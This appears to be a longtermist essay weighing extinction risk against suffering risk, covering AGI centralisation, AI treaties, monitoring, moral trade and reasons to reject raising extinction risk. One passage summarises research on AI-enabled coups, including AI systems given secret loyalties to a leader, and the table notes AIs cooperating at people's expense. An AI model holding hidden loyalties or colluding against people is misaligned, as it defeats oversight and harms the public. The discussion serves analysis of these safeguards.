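### How much added risk of dictatorship is acceptable

Count a good future as 1, extinction as 0 and a permanent dystopia as −*d*. Suppose that a measure moves *E* percentage points of probability from extinction to good futures, and *y* points from good futures to dystopia. Its value, in hundredths of a good future, is

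*E* − *y* × (1 + *d*)

Each point that moves to dystopia means a loss of 1 + *d*, because the harm of the dystopia replaces the good future. If *E* is 2, the measure breaks even when *y* is 2/(1 + *d*). If *d* is 0, meaning that dystopia is no worse than extinction, the measure can raise the risk of dystopia by at most 2 points without doing net harm. This limit falls to 0.2 points when *d* is 9, and to 0.02 points, or one chance in 5,000, when *d* is 99.

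The value of *d* depends on a person's exchange rate. In an earlier example, a surviving future contained 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. Suppose a dystopia contains 10 units of happiness and 20 of suffering.

| Exchange rate | Value of good future | Value of dystopia | *d* | Largest acceptable increase in dystopia |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95 | −10 | 0.1 | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 75 | −90 | 1.2 | 0.9 points |
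| 10 | 50 | −190 | 3.8 | 0.4 points |
| 15 | 25 | −290 | 11.6 | 0.16 points |
| 19 | 5 | −370 | 74 | 0.03 points |

The limit shrinks quickly as the exchange rate approaches 20, because the dystopia looks worse and the good future is barely worth having. Above 20, survival is bad on these numbers, so the measure does harm even if it adds no risk of dictatorship.

The size of *d* also depends on whether the regime expands. Caplan thinks a world dictatorship could survive stagnation and might become more stable because of it. A stagnant regime on Earth would be terrible for everyone under it, but its suffering would be tiny compared with the value of a happy civilisation spread across galaxies, so *d* would be close to 0 for someone with a moderate exchange rate. A strongly suffering-focused person might even think the regime less bad than a freer civilisation that filled other planets with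 suffering animals or digital minds. An AI-run regime could instead expand through space and exploit digital minds on an astronomical scale, which would make *d* very large. Baumann is especially worried about totalitarian lock-in under leaders with malevolent personalities.

Drugs or genetic engineering could make a population obedient without terror. Caplan thinks such a regime might be less violent than past ones, which would lower *d* for people who care mainly about suffering. People who value freedom for its own sake might still consider it a catastrophe. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* ranks stable totalitarianism below some other problems, mainly because it seems less likely.

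By Caplan's estimates, moving from a stable number of countries to a world government raises the probability of totalitarianism that lasts a thousand years by 24.9 percentage points. Many of those regimes would eventually fall. If one in ten became permanent, world government would add about 2.5 points of permanent dystopia and, at a *d* of 3, would need to prevent about 10 points of extinction risk to compensate. If all of them were permanent, it would need to prevent 24.9 points at a *d* of 0 and 99.6 at a *d* of 3, which would make it a very poor trade.

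Caplan also thinks there is less extinction risk to prevent. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that nuclear war was the only global catastrophe in the book that gave him pause. Someone who expects a 20% chance of extinction from AI has much more to gain from central control. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were truly doomed without decisive action, but he warns that totalitarian movements have often begun with exaggerated claims of an emergency.

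### A single AI project

One proposal would merge the leading Western efforts to build AGI into a single project. The government in charge would need to control most advanced chips, the best researchers and the finished AI systems, and be able to stop other companies from competing. Courts, legislators and allied governments could check the project, but only if they knew enough about it.

Defenders argue that fewer developers would take fewer dangerous risks. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of building an AI that kills everyone. The chance that at least one does so is about 23%, so merging them into one project with the same 5% chance cuts extinction risk by about 18 percentage points. At a *d* of 9, the merger is worthwhile if it raises the risk of permanent dystopia by less than about 1.8 points. But if all five projects use the same methods and would fail for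 the same reasons, their combined risk is already close to 5%, and merging them would barely reduce it.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development would be bad because it would concentrate power, though the researchers call the overall question very unclear. They suggest improving whichever arrangement emerges instead of trying to bring about a single project. The essay also argues that centralisation might not slow the race, because China might respond by speeding up its own work or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if the United States created the project to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause at a dangerous moment, even with a large lead.

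A single project could improve or worsen security, because it would make Chinese theft of AI systems harder but give China a stronger reason to try. Critics of Forethought's conclusion argue that several projects are only as secure as the least secure one, and that each additional project adds people who might leak information or spy. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which deliberately presents only the worries about a single project, still accepts that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

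Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people could use AI to seize a country. Leaders have traditionally needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and a coup can fail if enough refuse. A head of state could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to him. Developers could also give AI systems secret loyalties, or keep exclusive access to capabilities that help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues suggest safeguards that include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. These safeguards could help whether AI is developed by a single project or a competitive industry, but with a single project there would be fewer independent institutions to insist on them.

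An international project would divide control among governments. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI will become a world government in practice. In that case, the paper favors a coalition of democracies over a single government, a private company or a project open to every country. Members would have fixed shares of the votes, and a temporary agreement would require them to negotiate the permanent arrangements later. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would not violate their sovereignty.

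Those assurances may be the hardest part to deliver. If the project could govern the world, an outsider such as China would have to trust it not to, and might race or attack instead. Letting China join would reduce that danger but give an authoritarian government a share of control. Forethought also considers governing AGI as commercial infrastructure, on the model of Intelsat, an international organisation that operated communications satellites. Members would have commercial reasons to cooperate, but AGI could give the organisation the means to overpower them, which satellites never gave Intelsat.

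### Treaties to slow or stop advanced AI

A treaty could instead prevent everyone from building superintelligent AI, so that nobody controls it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants such a halt, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary servers, would have to keep it where inspectors could monitor it. The agreement would also ban research that could make superintelligence easier to build.

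Members would need powers to track chips, inspect data centres and investigate researchers, and their mutual distrust would lead them to check one another. Defenders can argue that this involves much less power than the panopticon, since most people own nothing that inspectors would need to see. It also leaves several independent states in place, which Caplan considers the main protection against permanent totalitarianism.

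This limited monitoring might have to expand. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year, after ten years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would be as effective as one of 10²⁷ today. Governments would have to lower the limit, monitor smaller computers or suppress the research behind the better methods. Suppressing research is the most worrying option for civil liberties because it requires deciding what scientists may study and share. MIRI acknowledges that new methods could weaken the agreement and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

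*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns of a similar outcome, in which attempts to keep AI away from dangerous actors go too far and lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime. A temporary halt to AI development is less likely to lead to such a regime than a permanent one, but it also reduces extinction risk less if developers resume before they know how to build AI safely.

The measures that companies and governments adopted or proposed in 2026 require much less power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators need access to a company's systems but no power over the public. They can warn of danger, but stopping a project requires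 someone with the authority to act on the warning.

Later that month, six technology companies signed a legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). On 4 October, Donald Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026).

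Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks, with the next due by November. Such a channel could prevent an accident from starting a war, but unlike the inspections under MIRI's treaty, it would not let either country confirm that the other had slowed its AI development. The current arrangements therefore add little risk of dictatorship but offer limited protection against a developer that decides to go ahead.

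### Protection that requires less power

Narrow monitoring covers only the few activities that could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and a few supervised companies that make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own machine. He warns that such measures protect against only some dangers and might work only for a time. They are most useful while a weapon needs rare equipment or expert knowledge.

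Verification can reveal less under what Bostrom calls "structured transparency", in which software gives each decision-maker only the information she legitimately needs. Under an AI treaty, a tamper-resistant device could confirm that a data centre had stayed below the agreed computing limit without revealing its programs or customers' data. Both sides would have to trust the device, and a government could try to replace it with one that revealed more. Letting every treaty member inspect the design would make such a replacement harder.

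Control can be divided so that no body can use a system alone. Suppose that five bodies each have an independent 10% chance of being controlled by someone who would abuse the system. If any one of them could operate it, the chance of abuse would be 41%. If three had to agree, the chance would fall to about 0.9%, and if all five had to agree, to one in 100,000. But if each body also had an independent 10% chance of blocking action in a real emergency, requiring all five to agree would create a 41% chance of failing to act, compared with about 0.9% if three were enough. These figures assume that the bodies are independent, which they might not be if one government appointed the members of all five or if all five relied on advice from the same AI system.

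An expiry date stops an emergency power from continuing through inertia, because people must choose to renew it. But a regime that has already taken control can renew its own powers. The limit is stronger if the system needs outside approval to keep working, for example if surveillance software or AI chips shut down without fresh authorisation from several governments. However, one of those governments might demand concessions in return for its approval.

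Which of these designs is best can depend on *d*. The effects below are invented, and the last three columns give each measure's value in hundredths of the value of a good future.

| Measure | Extinction prevented | Dystopia added | Value if *d* = 0 | Value if *d* = 9 | Value if *d* = 99 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Permanent mass surveillance | 2 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 | −3 | −48 |
| Mass surveillance with an expiry date | 1.5 points | 0.1 points | 1.4 | 0.5 | −8.5 |
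| Narrow monitoring of laboratories and chips | 1 point | 0.02 points | 0.98 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Vaccines and protective equipment | 0.5 points | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who thinks dystopia is no worse than extinction would choose permanent surveillance, although surveillance with an expiry date is nearly as good. At a *d* of 9, narrow monitoring is best. At 99, only the vaccines and equipment are worth having, but narrow monitoring would become worthwhile if better safeguards cut its added risk of dystopia from one in 5,000 to less than one in 10,000. Knutsson's objection to measures that add to the risk of large-scale suffering also favours the vaccines and equipment.

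## Improving values and political institutions

Vaccines and protective equipment lower extinction risk without giving any government new powers, but they don't improve the futures in which humanity survives. Measures that do improve those futures can appeal both to people focused on extinction risk and to people focused on suffering risk. Baumann's *Common ground for longtermists* lists four goals that almost all longtermists can share: better values, compromise instead of conflict, foresight, and a well-functioning political system. Each could lower both risks, but the evidence is much better for some of the steps toward these goals than for others.

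### Baumann's four priorities

Baumann uses "better values" to mean impartial altruism, concern for all beings that can suffer, and concern for both present and future individuals. Such values could lower s-risk fairly directly. Farmed animals can't vote or bargain, and digital minds may not be able to either, so their treatment depends largely on whether those in power care about them. The argument that better values also lower extinction risk assumes that people who care about future generations will do more to protect them.

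Better values may do little to reduce extinction risk, because people alive today already have strong reasons to prevent extinction. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) values one life at about $10 million, the American government's usual figure. At that rate, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country is worth more than $1 trillion to Americans. If governments spend far less than this, the main reason may be that people don't recognise the danger, rather than that they don't care about the future.

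It is also unclear how far a change in values would spread. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* points out that greater concern for one group might not increase concern for others, and that in many regions people now care less about their ancestors than they once did. A successful campaign for chicken welfare might therefore do little for digital minds. Baumann sets aside the question of how well moral advocacy works.

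Compromise has the best evidence of the four. Historians and political scientists have studied many wars that began when bargaining failed, and a large enough war could kill everyone. Wars have also led to terrible cruelty, but the claim that they could lead to astronomical suffering rests on assumptions about digital minds and threats between AIs. Baumann expects advanced technology to make compromise easier in peacetime too. Cultured meat, for example, could spare animals without making people change their diets, if it becomes cheap and good enough for them to buy.

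Foresight means examining dangerous technologies before building them, and deciding together what civilisation should do instead of leaving the outcome to economic competition. Baumann's examples include AI safety work and caution about space settlement. According to Forethought, people who worried about an AI takeover could once work almost only at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, but dozens of organisations now work on such risks. A neglected field can therefore grow, though its growth does not show that the risk has fallen. Lowering s-risk this way also depends on people who reflect carefully choosing futures with less suffering, and DiGiovanni doubts that they will.

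A better political system could prevent a permanent dictatorship and keep malevolent people out of power. Past totalitarian regimes were cruel, but none has been permanent, so the case that one could become permanent rests on arguments about future technology. Baumann says it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve politics. Even an excellent democracy might neglect those who can't vote. Forethought warns that people may deny AI systems welfare rights out of self-interest, so political reform may protect digital minds only if enough voters already care about them.

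### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, some of them with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that upside-focused people have neglected the quality of surviving futures. He compares two ways to improve the long-term future. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity avoids extinction and other catastrophes that would leave the future almost worthless, such as a permanent loss of control to AI. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be on average if humanity avoids them, on a scale where extinction is 0% and the best future humanity could realistically achieve is 100%. Then

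expected value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

The opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), uses 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which MacAskill says are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the value of the best one. Preventing every catastrophe would raise this to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

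The ratio varies enormously with the two estimates, as these examples from MacAskill and Forethought show.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from preventing all catastrophes | Gain from making all surviving futures the best possible | Second gain divided by first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
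| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

Nobody can solve either problem completely, but the ratios are the same for projects that solve an equal fraction of each. If the projects instead add one percentage point to either Surviving or Flourishing, the ratios still favour Flourishing but shrink to 8 in MacAskill's example and 99 in the last row. Forethought prefers to compare equal fractions, which favours Flourishing more.

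Survival work may also tend to save futures that are worse than average. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. A well-run world has a Flourishing of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, while a badly run one has a Flourishing of 1% and a 38% risk. Average Flourishing is therefore 10%, and the average risk is 20%. But if work prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, so the saved future has an expected Flourishing of only 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a fifth as much as it would be if the saved future had average Flourishing.

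A possible exception arises if AI needs much less computing power than people think. AI could then become dangerous sooner, but a good civilisation could also achieve more with the same resources, so the futures that AI safety work saves might be better than average. Forethought considers this argument weaker but accepts that this is debatable.

Human extinction might also be less bad than it seems if another civilisation took humanity's place. Forethought thinks that if humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation. It also thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our region of space if no civilisation from Earth did.

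A large problem is worth working on only if the work makes enough difference. Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving but 10 to 100 times harder to improve. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, whereas rights for AI systems and rules for dividing up space usually require laws and often treaties. Work in these new fields might also take too long to help if advanced AI arrives within about three years.

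Forethought says that these two factors roughly cancel out and estimates that Flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem. Multiplying the guesses would favour work on Flourishing by between 10 and 1,000 times. Yet MacAskill claims only that the two priorities are "in the same ballpark", because he is so unsure how much can be done about Flourishing. His caution seems right, because if Flourishing were 1,000 times harder to improve, instead of 10 to 100 times, the advantage would shrink to between 1 and 10 times. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the central argument as surprisingly robust but criticises the series for often speculating too much about how the future will go.

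### Where better futures and s-risk work differ

Forethought's calculation assumes that the average surviving future is better than extinction. A comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* calls a similar assumption in one of MacAskill's charts dangerous. At a high exchange rate, Flourishing could be negative. If it were −10%, preventing every catastrophe would lower the expected value of the future from −8% to −10%, but raising Flourishing to zero would still add 8 points. A reader in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* thought future people would be so different from us that the future's expected value should be zero. Survival would then be worth nothing in expectation, but improving surviving futures would still be worthwhile. The case for better futures is therefore less sensitive to moral views than the case for survival.

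That doesn't settle which improvements to make. MacAskill counts s-risks as a problem for Flourishing and says they could be the top priority on some values, but his series concentrates on making good futures better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three kinds of surviving future:

- a decent future has 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering;
- an excellent future has 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering;
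- a terrible future has no happiness and 1,000 units of suffering.

One project moves a percentage point of probability from decent futures to excellent ones, which adds 9 units of happiness and prevents no suffering. Another moves a fifth of a percentage point from terrible futures to decent ones, which adds 0.2 units of happiness and prevents about 2 units of suffering. The second project is better at exchange rates above about 4.4 units of happiness per unit of suffering.

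After accounting for his moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things. With the invented numbers, he would choose the first project at a weight of 4 and the second at a weight of 10. In practice, he suspects that work on the best futures is usually a higher priority than work on s-risks, because he expects missed opportunities to create good things to be more common than the creation of bad things, and because he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. He says this difficulty has led many people who work on s-risks to conclude that they are clueless. But he is "far from certain", and cluelessness about the far future would also weaken the case for trying to make it excellent.

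On some moral views, preventing small amounts of suffering is essential to a great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss views that limit how much good humanity can add to the universe. Suppose a happy society around a single star achieves half of that limit, and that good and bad things are added up separately. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars could then be close to the limit. But if it devoted just one star's resources to bad things, it could lose as much value as the one-star society gains, which is half the limit, and its future would no longer be mostly great. Someone with this view has a strong reason to prevent s-risks even if she gives happiness and suffering equal weight.

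The two groups can also disagree about which future is better, most obviously about whether to settle space. MacAskill tries to avoid such disputes by aiming for "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards the best futures without deciding in advance what they are. There, existential risk would be very low, many moral views would flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. Suffering-focused people could welcome the thoughtful decisions but worry about keeping so many futures open, since some would contain astronomical suffering.

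### How wider moral concern could increase suffering

Some longtermists hope to prevent s-risks by getting people to care about more kinds of beings. *Moral Circle Expansion* (Anthis 2021) argues that a lack of moral consideration already causes serious harm and could harm an astronomical number of future beings. *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* tentatively ranks such efforts above reducing extinction risk through AI alignment.

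People can care about a being without trying to prevent its suffering. In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* (2018), Vinding quotes Tomasik's observation that most people who care about wild animals want to preserve their habitats, although many of the animals suffer there. People who came to care about digital minds might similarly want to create as many happy ones as possible. Many classical utilitarians care about farmed animals but think it is permissible, or even good, to breed and eat them if their lives contain more happiness than suffering.

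A larger population could contain more suffering even if a much smaller share of it suffered. Suppose that people who don't care about digital minds would create 1,000 of them, of which 100 would suffer. People who do care would create 30,000 and treat them far better, so only 150 would suffer. The share falls from 10% to 0.5%, but 50 more minds suffer. There are also 28,950 more happy minds, so someone should welcome the change only if they think 579 happy lives or fewer can outweigh one miserable life.

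Vinding argues that people could accept enormous suffering even if they required far more happiness in return. He imagines people who would accept one day of the worst suffering in return for ten years of the most sublime happiness, a rate of about 3,650 to one. If 10³⁰ beings each lived for a century, these people could accept more than 10²⁸ years of the worst suffering. If they required 10¹⁵ times as much happiness, they could still accept more than 10 trillion years of such suffering.

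Vinding still expects wider moral concern to reduce suffering overall, though less reliably than promoting suffering-focused values would. He favours combining the two, because deeper concern about suffering would not help beings whom people ignored, and wider concern alone might lead people to accept great suffering among the beings they cared about.

Factory farming shows that indifference to animals does not keep their numbers small, and companies might create digital minds for their labour whether or not anybody cares about them. In that case, wider concern would improve the lives of many minds that would exist anyway. Mistaken ideas about what animals or digital minds need may also be easier to correct than indifference, provided people don't make them permanent first.

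Moral concern for others can also make them targets for threats, just as an AI's concern for people gives its rivals a reason to threaten those people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third "Better Futures" essay, gives an example in which Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her resources.

The essay illustrates how much damage such threats could do with a hypothetical case in which 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats in the worst possible way and the other 99% go to creating as much good as possible. If good and bad things count equally, the future still achieves 98% of its potential value. If bad things count 10 times as much as good things, it achieves 89%, and if they count 100 times as much, it is worse than nothing.

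Concern for digital minds can also protect them. If most people are indifferent to digital minds but could treat them better with little sacrifice, a minority that cares could pay the majority to do so. The effect of wider concern on suffering therefore depends partly on whether institutions can enforce such bargains and stop threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill have not studied threats in depth, and they note that researchers hesitate to publish on them because learning about threats can make threats more likely. They are also unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

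### Stronger institutions in the wrong hands

An institution strong enough to protect digital minds could also harm them. To enforce a ban on torturing such minds, a government might have to inspect the computers that run them and punish violators. Cruel rulers who took over that government could use the same access to take control of the computers.

Suppose the future contains 4 units of suffering under decent rulers and 40 under cruel ones, and there is a 5% chance that cruel rulers take power. Expected suffering is 5.8 units. A reform makes the government more effective, so that decent rulers cut suffering to 3 units and cruel ones increase it to 80. Expected suffering rises to 6.85 units. The reform would reduce expected suffering only if the chance of cruel rulers were below about 2.4%. A reform that cut the chance of cruel rulers from 5% to 4% without making the government more effective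 would lower expected suffering from 5.8 to 5.44 units.

Extinction risk depends less on who governs than s-risk does. Even most cruel rulers want to survive, so they have a reason to use an effective government to stop a deadly pandemic. Making governments more effective may therefore lower extinction risk under both good and bad rulers, but it is likely to lower s-risk only if there are strong limits on power.

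Decent rulers can also do harm by trying too hard to prevent moral mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society could become so meddling and risk-averse that it stifled the freedom and openness needed for moral progress. For example, a government that required everyone to hold its current view of animal welfare might keep people from discovering that the view was wrong.

### Likely effects of the main interventions

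The table gives the likely direction of each effect, but not its size. The effect on s-risk includes changes in both the chance that humanity survives and the quality of the futures in which it does.

| Intervention | Extinction risk | S-risk | What could change the effect on s-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics that could kill everyone | Lower | Probably higher | A much worse civilisation would replace humanity, or the work also makes governments more cooperative |
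| Preventing nuclear war and other causes of collapse | Slightly lower | Unclear | Lower if survivors would probably rebuild a clearly worse civilisation |
| Shelters | Lower | Probably higher | Shelters also keep society stable during smaller disasters |
| Emergency food | Slightly lower | Unclear | Lower if it mainly keeps governments working or preserves good institutions |
| Colonies on other planets | Lower, unless colonies lead to war | Higher | Little effect if people never settle other stars |
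| AI alignment | Lower | Neutral to lower | Higher if near misses are common or cruel people control the AI |
| AI designs far from the worst outcomes | Little change | Lower | Designers may be unable to keep AI systems from learning what people fear most |
| Cooperation between AI systems | Lower | Lower | AIs may cooperate at the expense of people or digital minds |
| Surrogate goals | Little change | Lower | Threateners may not believe in them or may ignore them |
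| Mass surveillance or world government | Lower | Higher | Less harmful if power stays divided or a dictatorship never leaves Earth |
| AI treaties and narrow monitoring | Lower | Unclear | Lower if a delay leads to safer AI, higher if monitoring grows into permanent control |
| Safeguards against AI-enabled coups | Little direct change | Lower | Those who control AI may be able to remove the safeguards |
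| More effective governments | Lower | Unclear | Lower only if strong limits keep cruel rulers from taking control |
| Wider moral concern | Slightly lower | Probably lower | Higher if people create many more minds or concern attracts threats |
| Greater concern about suffering | Little change | Lower | Threats of suffering become more effective |

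## Compromise between the two priorities

Several of these measures lower one risk but leave the other unchanged or make it worse, so the two groups will often want to spend money differently. They can still have reasons to act together, because some people are unsure which group is right, and those who are sure may get more of what they want by making a deal.

### Uncertainty between moral views

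Suppose three projects cost the same. One, perhaps a shelter, reduces only extinction risk. Another, perhaps research on surrogate goals, reduces only s-risk. The third, perhaps an effort to prevent an AI arms race, reduces both.

| Project | Value on the extinction-focused view | Value on the s-risk-focused view |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extinction-only | 10 | −2 |
| S-risk-only | 1 | 8 |
| Joint | 7 | 7 |

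A donor who can't decide between the two views can weight each by her credence in it. If her credence in the extinction-focused view is *c*, the extinction-only project is worth 12*c* − 2, the s-risk-only project is worth 8 − 7*c*, and the joint project is worth 7. The joint project is her best choice if *c* is between about 14% and 75%, although neither view ranks it first.

This calculation assumes that both views measure value on the same scale. Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* mentions two ways to avoid that assumption. One is MacAskill's "variance voting", which rescales the views so that the values each assigns to the available options have the same variance. In this example, the range of credences that favour the joint project becomes 12% to 71%. The other is an imagined "moral parliament", in which each view has delegates in proportion to the donor's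 credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what she should do.

Gloor advises undecided people to ask first whether studying population ethics further is worth their time. If not, they should act on the views they find plausible. Someone with no idea which side is right should support many projects that both views favour, and few that harm one side without helping the other much more. His examples of projects both favour include AI safety work that avoids the worst failures, international cooperation, concern for non-human minds and better decision-making in institutions. A project that one view opposes can still be worth supporting. At a credence of 90% in the extinction-focused view, the extinction-only project is worth 8.8, more than the joint project.

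He also suggests a version for whole communities. If people who think hard about population ethics tend to settle on one of a few positions and then rarely change their minds, members of a community could skip the individual reflection. They would all support projects that suit all the common positions, weighted by how many people would reach each one after long reflection. They would then have no incentive to advance their own view at the expense of others. But they would need to estimate those numbers fairly accurately, and anyone already convinced of one view would have to give weight to views they reject.

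### Gains from trade

People can benefit from cooperation without doubting their own views. The philosopher Toby Ord used the term "moral trade" in a 2015 article for exchanges that are possible because people's moral views differ. For example, someone worried about factory farming might donate to a poverty charity if one of its supporters gives up meat. Tomasik argued in a 2013 essay, *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, that groups competing to shape the future can often all do better by compromising.

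Suppose that each group in the example can pay for one project, and that a second joint project is as valuable as the first. These are the totals for each combination of choices:

| What the groups fund | Extinction-focused group | S-risk group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each funds its own project | 11 | 6 |
| Both fund joint projects | 14 | 14 |
| Only the extinction-focused group funds a joint project | 8 | 15 |
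| Only the s-risk group funds a joint project | 17 | 5 |

If both switch to joint projects, the extinction-focused group gains 3 units and the s-risk group gains 8. Both would still gain from less valuable joint projects, as long as each project is worth more than 5.5 units to the extinction-focused group and more than 3 to the s-risk group.

### What breaks a deal

The first difficulty is enforcement. Once the s-risk group has paid for a joint project, the extinction-focused group would get 17 units by going back to its own project, instead of 14. The s-risk group has a similar temptation, since it could get 15. No court would enforce a promise like this between donors, so each has to trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings help, because breaking a promise can then end all future cooperation. If it does, the extinction-focused group does better by keeping its word whenever the chance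 of another round is above one half, while the s-risk group needs a chance of only one in nine.

Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that some agents have a reason to cooperate even if they can never communicate or punish each other. In a large enough universe, many distant agents probably reason much as we do but have different values. If we decide to respect their values, that is evidence that they will respect ours. By the same reasoning, the extinction-focused group would have reason to choose the joint project if it thought the other group was more than 75% likely to make the same choice. The s-risk group would need that chance to be above 56%.

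Causal decision theorists reject this argument because one group's choice does not cause the other's. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, a working paper by MacAskill, Oesterheld and three colleagues, argues that altruists may have grounds to follow such reasoning even if they think it is probably mistaken. If it is correct, each decision is correlated with those of many similar agents, which makes the stakes much higher. But the argument is weaker for two groups on Earth that know they think differently.

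Unequal budgets limit what the smaller group can get. Suppose the extinction-focused group can pay for nine projects and the s-risk group for one. Without a deal, the extinction-focused group's total is 91 and the s-risk group's is −10. If all ten projects were joint, each group would get 70, which is less than the larger group gets without a deal, so it would refuse. It gains 6 when the s-risk group makes its only project joint and loses 3 for each of its own that it switches, so it will switch two at most. If each group switches one project, the totals rise to 94 and −2. Both groups gain, but the s-risk group would still be better off if nobody had funded anything.

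The groups may also disagree about the baseline, meaning what each would have done without a deal. If the extinction-focused group had always planned to fund a joint project, its promise to do so adds nothing, and the s-risk group gives up 1 unit and gains nothing. Ord recognised that moral traders have to trust each other about the baseline as well as about what they actually do. A group could also worsen the baseline on purpose, for example by planning a campaign against survival research so that others would pay it to stop. That would be extortion, so a fair deal has to exclude plans made only to gain bargaining power.

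### Why s-risk advocates reject raising extinction risk

Trying to make extinction more likely would be the most extreme refusal to compromise, and Gloor says that downside-focused altruists should not do it. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller set of reasons. It was written on behalf of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which ran the Foundational Research Institute at the time.

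Trying to raise extinction risk in order to reduce suffering would violate people's rights, and almost everybody, including most effective altruists, would oppose it. It would also destroy trust and the chance of a compromise between the two priorities.

Uncertainty is a further reason, because nobody could reverse the result of a mistaken judgement. The guidelines refer readers to the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom has described. When many people could each take an action alone, the one who does is likely to be the one who most overestimates its value. If 100 people each have an independent 2% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful act would be good, there is an 87% chance that at least one will.

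Vollmer and colleagues also expect that violence would ruin their own cause. People who work on s-risks would lose donors, recruits and access to AI alignment researchers, and if the public came to despise them, they could do no further work. Finally, violence would very probably fail or backfire, and so plausibly increase suffering, because most catastrophes would leave survivors, who might rebuild a crueller civilisation.

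The concerns about reputation and survivors depend on circumstances, and neither would apply in a thought experiment where an act was secret and certain to succeed. Someone who is certain of her view has no reason to compromise because of moral uncertainty, and someone who expects nothing in return has little reason to cooperate for mutual benefit.

Other reasons don't depend on the consequences in this way. Gloor thinks morality includes respect for other people's life goals as well as care for those who suffer. As long as people want the future to continue, that respect counts against extinction, however much suffering is forecast. Knutsson's ethics of risk supports a similar conclusion, because the victims have not consented. A strict consequentialist who rejects both ideas has only reasons that depend on circumstances, but in the real world those all count against extinction too.

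Vollmer and colleagues call violence of this kind unacceptable whatever arguments people offer for it, and say that anyone who advocates it is unwelcome in their community. They don't rest this rule on any one theory, and they admit that they don't know exactly what makes such violence wrong. A fixed rule is safer here than case-by-case calculation, since the people most likely to break it are those who trust their own calculations too much.

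The rule does not require anyone to support survival work. In the 2025 *Discussion Thread*, someone asked a participant who expected the future to be bad why, on that view, people shouldn't try to raise extinction risk. One reply was that this would be hard to do without lying or killing. Another was that persuading people not to work on something harmful doesn't break the norms against either. When a reader asked whether EAF's guidelines discouraged arguing for priorities other than extinction risk, EAF similarly replied that such arguments seemed fine, but that advocating voluntary extinction might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing.

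### The communication guidelines of 2019

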